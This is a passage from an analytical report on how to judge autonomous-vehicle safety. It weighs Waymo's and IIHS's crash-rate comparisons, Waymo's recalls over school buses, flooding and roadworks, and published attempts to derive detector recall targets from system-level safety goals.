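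Bansal and colleagues encountered this problem in their tests. Their test network, TransFuser++, drives end to end but also outputs objects and lanes, which the safety layer could read. It had no input for the safety layer to send back obstacles the network had missed, so the network could not plan a way around them. The safety layer could only make the car slow down or brake. The researchers had to test replanning separately, in another simulator with a conventional planner.

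Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, describes a middle course in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Engineers can train its model from end to end, but the model also outputs objects and road features. A separate validation layer in the car uses this information to check each planned path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo competes with companies that use end-to-end networks, so it has a reason to stress the risks of those networks.

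An independent survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), similarly finds that public evidence of safety still consists mostly of benchmark results and that formal guarantees are much less developed. It predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner while the car is driving. Developers can add these without giving up end-to-end learning.

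But such a mechanism can be complex. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the validation layer "AI-based". It checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The layer may well catch more dangerous paths than a fixed rule would, but engineers cannot review it line by line as they can a steering limiter. They have to measure how often it lets a dangerous path through and how often it blocks a safe one, and Waymo publishes neither figure.

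## The view that vehicles should be judged by their record on the road

Waymo publishes how often its cars crash, but not how often its validation layer lets a dangerous path through. Some people think only the crash figure should matter to the public. They consider a fleet safe if it injures fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do on the same streets, whatever its detector's miss rate. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, said such technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by isolated incidents.

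Like any test of the complete car, a crash count includes crashes from causes that no engineer listed. It also reflects how other drivers react to a robotaxi. Counting crashes avoids having to convert a detector's misses per image into injuries per hour. On this view, a target for the detector is a development tool, useful only if it lowers the crash rate.

### The distance needed, and the distance driven

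For a long time, automated cars had not driven far enough to be judged by their record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were reliable. American traffic then killed about 1.1 people per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to cover roughly 275 million miles without a death, by the test-distance formula, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. Showing a modest improvement, such as 20%, would take billions of miles, because a fleet that is only slightly better still has fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence on deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

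Waymo has since accumulated the distance by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver, according to Waymo's data page. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, so the fleet now adds about four million miles a week.

### Waymo's figures and how it matches them

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires of companies operating automated vehicles. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, whoever was at fault. These are the totals to June 2026:

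| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes used to calculate each rate (about 3, 183 and 80) and leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

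Waymo builds that benchmark from crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

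The match between Waymo's driving and the human data is incomplete. Human mileage data come as annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. None of Waymo's cities has much snow.

The reductions vary by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 169 to 88, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

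Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In its summary, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The newest figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, are 93%, 86% and 96%.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion without depending on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the advantage does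 not come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, repeated the comparison with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. Counting only these crashes removes the many small scrapes that companies must report but ordinary drivers don't.

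Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

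The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven very few miles there.

In San Francisco, the human benchmark depends heavily on the method used. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27, less than a fifth as high. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts its cars use, whereas IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area. But IIHS also leaves out Waymo's minor crashes, so the estimated reductions in injury crashes are closer, at 76% for IIHS and 90% for Waymo. For all cities together, the two methods give nearly equal reductions of 81% and 82%. A company could mislead readers by comparing a narrow count of its own crashes with a high human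 benchmark, but Waymo does not appear to have done that.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every company that files reports. The share of crashes in which one car turns across the path of an oncoming one was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, although this result depends partly on how a language model classified the reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal by construction. Excluding the dominant operator gave a similar estimate of 14 per 100, but the interval ran from 0 to 45. The mix of crash types does not show how often a fleet crashes.

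Jang also found a weakness in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. When the language model read them to decide which vehicle had struck the other, it identified the automated vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the contact data pointed to it. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so their count of crashes in which a robotaxi was the striking vehicle could be too low.

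Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS kept, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats are also unlikely to explain Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. Empty cars therefore explain part of the difference in crash severity, but not the fall in the number of crashes.

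### Deaths and the other operators

The data are not enough to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. According to IIHS data, human drivers had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly one in the 50 million miles that Waymo covered in the study. Waymo had none, but that is also a likely result for an average human fleet over the same distance.

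Over 271 million miles, drivers at the same rate would have about six such crashes. The difference would be statistically significant only if a fleet had no more than one, including crashes in which a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi. Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence, but they depend on the company's own model of how its car would have behaved.

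Much less data is public for other companies. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but nobody outside those companies can turn the counts into rates. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

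Judging fleets by their record therefore requires a change in the rules first. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. While publication is voluntary, companies with poor results have a reason not to publish. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the present system could not monitor a large expansion.

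### Koopman's case against positive risk balance alone

Waymo's figures come close to demonstrating a positive risk balance for injuries. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even perfect figures would not be enough to establish that a vehicle is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, treats a better average safety record as one of several conditions that a safe vehicle must meet.

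Total deaths do not show who bears the remaining risk. A fleet could halve the total and still kill more pedestrians, who gain nothing from its comfort or convenience. The evidence the EU requires for each scenario could reveal such a shift.

Another concern is careless driving. A court does not excuse a driver for running a red light just because the driver has had fewer crashes than average. Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to meet a similar duty of care each time they drive. Recurring dangerous behaviour also needs correcting even when the overall record is good, as already happens with vehicle recalls.

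The data partly answer the first concern. If Waymo's cars had shifted risk from occupants to people outside, injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists would have risen. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, 9 with cyclists, compared with 65, and 8 with motorcyclists, compared with 43. Earlier data were too sparse to settle this. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes involving cyclists, from which they calculated a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's published categories still do not separate children from adults, or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a problem confined to one of those groups might not show up in the data.

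An average over all hours is also not enough, because it can hide a problem in particular conditions. Jang cites an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The first group did better in most matched situations, but was about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk. The study is weak evidence about Waymo in particular because it mixed driverless cars with driver assistance.

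Critics also question the comparison with average drivers, which is easier to pass than the UN regulation's comparison with a competent driver. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than the average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". If sober and attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, an 82% reduction relative to the average would be a 64% reduction relative to them. Waymo tests collision avoidance before release against a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. This is a fair reason to use average drivers in the public comparison, but it does not show whether the cars would meet the UN benchmark.

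A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles the fleet adds. Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. At an 82% lower injury rate, 100 robotaxi miles cause about as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. The fleet therefore reduces injury crashes if every 100 miles it drives, including miles without passengers, replace more than 18 miles that people would have driven.

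### School buses, floods and roadworks

Three Waymo recalls in 2025 and 2026, none of which began with a rise in injuries, show that vehicles can have a good average safety record and still have defects.

The first concerned school buses, which US drivers must not pass while red lights flash and children get on or off. Waymo describes the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars would slow or stop for the bus and then drive on while the lights were still flashing. A software feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it. The fault was in prediction and in how planning used it, since the car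 had already stopped for the bus.

Waymo found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Police issued 12 citations before the company finished installing a fix on 17 November, and there were no collisions. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, so the company did not rely on that comparison alone.

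The incidents continued after the fix was installed. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

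A comparison with the surrounding traffic would therefore have made the robotaxi look normal. Koopman sees this as the problem, because the law protects the children whatever other drivers do. He writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

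The second recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure of planning, in which the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, so even a detector that missed nothing would not have helped. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the software responds to water it detects.

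Perception may have played a part in the third recall. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This explanation covers both planning and perception failures, and the report does not separate the incidents by cause. Waymo suspended freeway driving until it had changed the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

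Waymo's crash comparison, though favourable, covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed this dangerous behaviour on freeways. The company expanded freeway driving to San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, but says it still has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis.

In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child near a primary school, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. If investigators decide that the car should have been going more slowly, the fault would lie in its planning, even though it saw the child and braked. No official finding on the cause has appeared yet.

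Supporters of the record-based view can point out that these cases do not favour component targets either. A limit on missed detections would not have prevented the school bus or flood incidents. Waymo discovered most of the problems by monitoring its cars and reviewing individual events, some of which had harmed nobody. These reviews are also evidence from the road, but unlike a crash rate, they require someone to decide that a behaviour is wrong before it causes a crash.

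### Whether a record carries over to new software

The August 2025 release is also relevant to a more general objection, that a crash record describes the software that produced it, while Waymo's totals combine every version since driverless service began. Waymo argues that pooling is justified because smaller samples have less statistical power, and because researchers have long studied other safety technologies by grouping different makers' versions together.

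The long-run figures give that defence some support, because Waymo has kept its average crash rate low across many software updates. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with 64% in a 2017 study of Google's early cars and 55% in a 2024 study of Waymo's. Waymo's own figure for the reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles and still 82% at 271 million, so the most recent 100 million miles must have gone about as well as the earlier ones, even though the software changed and Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison.

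But this is evidence about the company's development process more than about any single release. At four million miles a week, a new release would have to drive for about three and a half weeks without causing a serious injury to establish, with 95% confidence, that it was better than Waymo's human benchmark. For fatal crashes, at the rate in the IIHS data, this would take about eight months. Waymo began replacing the August 2025 release after less than three months, so evidence on deaths will nearly always be about software that is no longer in use.

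The problem is worse for rare situations. If one injury crash in a thousand involves a school bus, a release that makes those crashes ten times as frequent raises total injury crashes by less than 1%, far too little to notice in a quarterly update. Passing a test against the total therefore does not show that a changed component still works in every situation where its predecessor did.

Some researchers combine the driving record with earlier evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, one of them objects that Kalra and Paddock treated the car as if only its mileage were known. No company would put a car on the road without reasons to think it safe, and safe driving then adds to that confidence. The researcher's group has extended the calculation to cover changes in the car or its use. The researcher also warns that strong claims remain hard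 to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify beforehand. That earlier confidence has to come from tests, analysis and requirements on the components.

### Permission for the first miles

The same dependence affects the decision to let a fleet start operating. If only a record on the road can prove safety, the first passengers and the people around them are part of the experiment. Pedestrians have not agreed to this, and a good result later does not compensate anyone injured in the meantime.

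Defenders reply that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND, which found that introducing cars early, when they are only slightly better than human drivers, could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is sound if the cars are slightly better from the start, but before deployment there is no road record to show that they are.

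A gradual start gives an unsafe early version few chances to hurt people. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Minor crashes also accumulate long before serious ones, and a company can stop if they are too frequent. Watching for minor crashes works better for faults that cause many of them than for a fault that stays harmless until, say, a child steps out from behind a bus.

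A fleet's record is therefore a good way to check whether a developer's earlier safety claims were right, and the evidence on Waymo's injury crashes is strong enough for that. But the record cannot replace the claims. Waymo takes the same position on its data page. It says that the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses its safety case and its own acceptance criteria to decide whether each release is ready, before the release has a record.

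## Whether a road-safety target can be turned into a detection rate

A new release has no record on the road, so its developer needs a pass mark to decide from tests whether the detector is good enough. Supporters of risk budgets think engineers can calculate the mark, while supporters of safety cases treat it largely as a judgement. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the calculation can be done, but few published examples show the whole calculation.

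### A stop sign, from misses per 1,000 miles to a score of 0.90

Hawkins's guide to ISO/PAS 8800 contains one of the fuller road examples, a stop-sign detector. The example starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs along that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect then specifies how many detections the car needs to stop safely, and how far from the sign it needs them.

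Hawkins derives three requirements for the learned component. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It must avoid reporting a sign where there is none, "with a probability > 99% per frame". And it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins then uses a single requirement in place of all three, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

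| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed per 1,000 miles | none given | Attributed to an analysis in line with ISO 26262 |
| Chance of missing one sign | none given | Method described, no calculation |
| Detections needed per sign | none given | Depends on frame rate and decision software |
| Detection distance | 80 metres | Depends on speed and braking, no calculation |
| Share of frames | 95% | Asserted |
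| Mean average precision | 0.90 | Asserted as an acceptable trade-off |

The steps are in a sensible order, but nobody can calculate the 95% without values for the three quantities. The 80 metres does roughly agree with a simple calculation, in which a car at 45 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 77 metres to stop.

The 95% detection rate can't be checked against the original target, because the rate is measured per frame and the target per sign. Suppose a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and the target allows it to miss one. A detector that meets the 95% rate might miss no signs if its missed frames are scattered, or 25 if it fails on every frame of one sign in 20.

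The wording on false detections is also ambiguous. It could mean that the detector must report nothing in more than 99% of frames without a sign, which would allow up to 360 false detections an hour. Or it could mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow any number of false detections at lower confidence.

### What one composite score can hide

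A detector's recall and precision depend on the score threshold, which is the minimum score a box needs before the car uses it. To calculate average precision, testers sort all the boxes by score, plot precision against recall as they work down the list, and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Mean average precision is the average over all classes of object and, in some benchmarks, over several limits for how much a box must overlap the true one. Hawkins specifies neither the overlap limit nor the score threshold the car would use.

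A detector can reach 0.90 and still breach any of the three original requirements:

- **Missed signs.** Suppose a detector finds 92% of the signs, never finds the rest, and ranks every correct box above every false one. Its average precision is 0.92, which passes, but its recall is below 95%.
- **False signs.** Like precision, the score depends on how common real signs are in the test. If nearly every image shows one, the score reveals little about false alarms on an open road.
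- **Position.** A box that is 5% too small in both dimensions still overlaps the true box by 90%. If the car judges distance by the apparent size of the sign, it will place a sign 80 metres away about four metres too far off, more than three times the permitted error.

Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements. For position, he asks them to show that a box poor enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But even if that is true, a box could pass the score and still break the limit. Developers need to show that a detector that passes the score stays within the limit.

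The score is still useful for comparing models. In the example, the selected model stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches half its maximum strength, and Hawkins suggests that the vehicle team could limit how much fog the car drives in. That limit would then depend on the 0.90, which has no derivation. Hawkins wrote the guide to illustrate a process, so the numbers may be just placeholders. A real project could avoid the problem by testing the three requirements separately.

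### A derivation for taxiing aircraft

A complete calculation exists for a similar task in aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. The work was done at NASA's Ames Research Center, and each step has a number:

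1. A faulty alert is a minor failure, because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives missed signs 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
3. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. Detection starts at 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the network gets the 12 images that Pai assumes.
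4. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

If the network misses the sign in a tenth of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches the target at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by requiring a miss rate of at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9.

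Pai also calculates that the team needs 26,393 independent test samples for the measured miss rate to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing from the true rate by more than 0.012.

Other people can find and correct errors in a derivation that shows every step, which they can't do with the 95% figure for stop signs. An earlier derivation for the same system, by Dmitriev and colleagues in 2024, required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. Under Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

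The weak point is the assumption that successive images of one sign are independent. Pai concedes that they are not, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with real image sequences. This defence works for the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which applies however the misses are distributed, but not for the recall figure, because a recall of 0.9 is enough to meet the target only if the misses are independent. To verify the target directly at 95% confidence, a team would need about 15,000 encounters with signs and no failures.

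The derivation also covers only missed signs, not false alerts. Requiring fewer detections makes misses rarer but false alerts more common. Pai calls the requirements too optimistic until the method includes false alerts.

The problem is harder for cars, and Pai found little help in the automotive literature. Studies of pedestrian detection gave performance targets and reasons for their choice of metrics, but explained little about how the target values followed from a safety objective.

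### Linking missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues described the same gap in 2021. They cite a safety-case template that gives two sample claims without connecting them: that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images.

Their linking safety case is a chain of inequalities between the vehicle's crash limit and the detector's test results. Engineers first divide the limit among hazardous patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it, such as approaching a stopped car and missing it in at least 14 frames. For each pattern:

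crash rate ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash probability

In the case study described earlier, the **exposure** is 80 approaches to a stopped car per hour. The **misperception rate** is the probability that the errors occur during one approach. Salay and colleagues calculate it for each condition that affects the detector, such as a crowded scene, and weight the results by how common each condition is. The **crash probability** is the probability that the errors lead to a crash once they have occurred. Salay and colleagues set it to 1, although 14 scattered misses may do no harm.

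The lowest-level measure in the chain counts only misses of the car directly ahead, so missing a car parked at the roadside does not affect it. A single recall requirement therefore becomes a set of requirements, one for each hazard and condition. When developers retrain the detector, they repeat the tests for these requirements and recalculate the higher-level limits. A vehicle team could use the result to judge how much a drop in recall from 98% to 96% adds to the risk of a crash.

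The formulas can also be used to convert a safety target into a maximum miss rate. For example, a target might allow missed detections to cause the car to hit a stopped vehicle at most once in 100 million hours. With 80 approaches an hour, the detector may fail in at most one approach in eight billion, which corresponds to missing about 2.6% of frames under the binomial formula in the case study. The upper limit measured in ordinary scenes was 6.7%. Cutting that rate by about 60% would appear to reduce the risk some 90,000-fold, which is implausible. The formula gives this result because it multiplies misses as if they were independent.

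The chain is also incomplete at the top, where Salay and colleagues include a term for crashes that fit none of the listed patterns but give it no value in the case study. They suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which would leave 0.6%. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways. They work through only one pattern in the case study, so they give no total for the car.

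### From perception errors to time between collisions

Oboril and colleagues, at Intel and Mobileye, use a shorter calculation. They multiply the rate of safety-relevant perception errors by the probability that the traffic is dangerous when an error occurs. The inverse of the result is the mean time between collisions.

The researchers apply the model to following another vehicle on a German motorway. Human drivers there have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours, and the researchers want an automated car to average at least a million hours between such crashes. Drone recordings of motorway traffic show that missing the vehicle ahead would matter about 20% of the time. The car may therefore have at most one severe miss per 200,000 hours (5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour).

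The researchers also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a detector's misses to a collision rate, using a lidar detector called PointPillars. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses totalling 17 frames, which the model converted to a rate of one collision every 25 minutes. Salay and colleagues used the same detector design and calculated an upper limit of about one dangerous event per 125 hours.

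The two studies used different roads and data, and three misses are too few for a precise estimate. They also count misses differently. Oboril and colleagues treat every missed frame as a new chance of a collision, while Salay and colleagues require 14 missed frames in one approach. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each, and they planned to add the duration of errors later. Until someone adds it, a developer cannot convert the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour into a recall figure. Oboril and colleagues also caution that PointPillars is an academic detector with a recall of about 90%, and they expect a production system with several sensors to do much better.

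*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes the opposite, that a collision happens only if the detector misses the object in every available frame. With 12 frames and a miss rate of 10%, that would happen once in a trillion encounters. Under Pai's six-detection rule, the same miss rate leads to a failure once in 20,000 encounters. A detection rate therefore can't be translated into a level of safety until engineers specify how the rest of the car uses the detections.

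Few later papers appear to build directly on either proposal. Salay and colleagues published a journal version of theirs in 2022. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a separate model in which the effect of a perception failure depends on whether the car should be braking at the time, and how hard. This addresses part of what the simple multiplication leaves out.

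Researchers have made more progress in deriving required detection distances than required detection probabilities. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Ye and Wang that uses the shape of the road and the motion of the vehicles to derive how far, and in which directions, a car must detect traffic when it joins a freeway. But perception research generally does not carry such requirements through the complete vehicle design. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still calls translating functional goals into low-level specifications "a major open issue".

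### How engineers set the figure in practice

Interviews suggest that companies have no established method either. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven groups between December 2021 and April 2022. Breaking down requirements came up in every interview, and 17 of the 19 participants discussed it.

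Some participants described the process that the standards expect, in which engineers start with a top-level requirement, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, then design an architecture and divide the requirement among its parts. One participant said that engineers use several sensors and algorithms in parallel so that each component gets a "reasonable" requirement. Another rejected the approach, saying that requirements could never capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle. That participant's team starts with rough requirements and refines them through road tests.

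Participants had particular trouble with thresholds. One asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. Another could estimate the accuracy a driving function needed, but not how precisely people should label the training images. Participants could not reveal their actual targets because of confidentiality, so the study shows that engineers find the task difficult, but not how far their targets are from calculated values.

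*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) suggests that thresholds also go out of date. The study is based on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes, held between March and June 2025. It concludes that companies retrain models and replace sensors faster than they update the accuracy thresholds and acceptance criteria. The documents may therefore describe an earlier version of the system.

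Two interviewees described methods that need no derived threshold. A machine-learning engineer at Cruise said the main requirement was that any loss of performance be justified by a gain somewhere more important. This compares a new model with the old one, so it cannot show that either is safe. An architect at Volvo said the team calculates accuracy for every scenario and takes the worst. This prevents a good average from hiding poor accuracy in one scenario, but it does not determine what accuracy is acceptable.

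Both studies recruited largely from the Swedish car industry, partly through the researchers' own contacts. Their findings agree but may not reflect what companies such as Waymo or BMW do. Saeeda and Abraham also did not measure whether outdated thresholds had led to more perception errors.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Ordinary recall counts missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane the same as missing a car ten metres ahead on a collision course. Several research groups have tried to correct this before anyone sets a threshold. Some give more weight to objects that are close or approaching fast. Philion and colleagues compare the path a planner produces from the detector's output with the path it would produce from the true scene.

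*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes each error by the braking or steering it would demand. If the detector has missed a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v needs to brake at

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where t is the response time, set to 0.3 seconds. At 54 km/h, a car that first detects the object at 50 metres needs a gentle 2.5 m/s². At 20 metres it needs 7.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

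The researchers, from CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, tested the measures on two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. In one recording, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. It never required hard braking, but the total loss of speed was 26 km/h. In another, the detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, yet the braking needed peaked at only 2.4 m/s².

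The length of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger. But the 65% to 93% range depends on the threshold the researchers chose, and their first filter ignores lanes and traffic rules, so it can flag objects the car would never hit. They recommend using the measures to find the errors most worth studying, not as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

Developers can also train a detector using safety scores. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, connected a camera detector to a simulated car. They scored each drive on whether the car avoided collisions, kept enough distance, avoided needless braking, and kept moving. One version of the detector learned from these scores, another from the accuracy of its bounding boxes, and a third from both.

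| Measure | Trained on box accuracy | Trained on driving rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on objects that affect the rules, clear weather | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear weather | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Total violation score, clear weather | 106 | 76 |
| Total violation score, fog | 479 | 129 |

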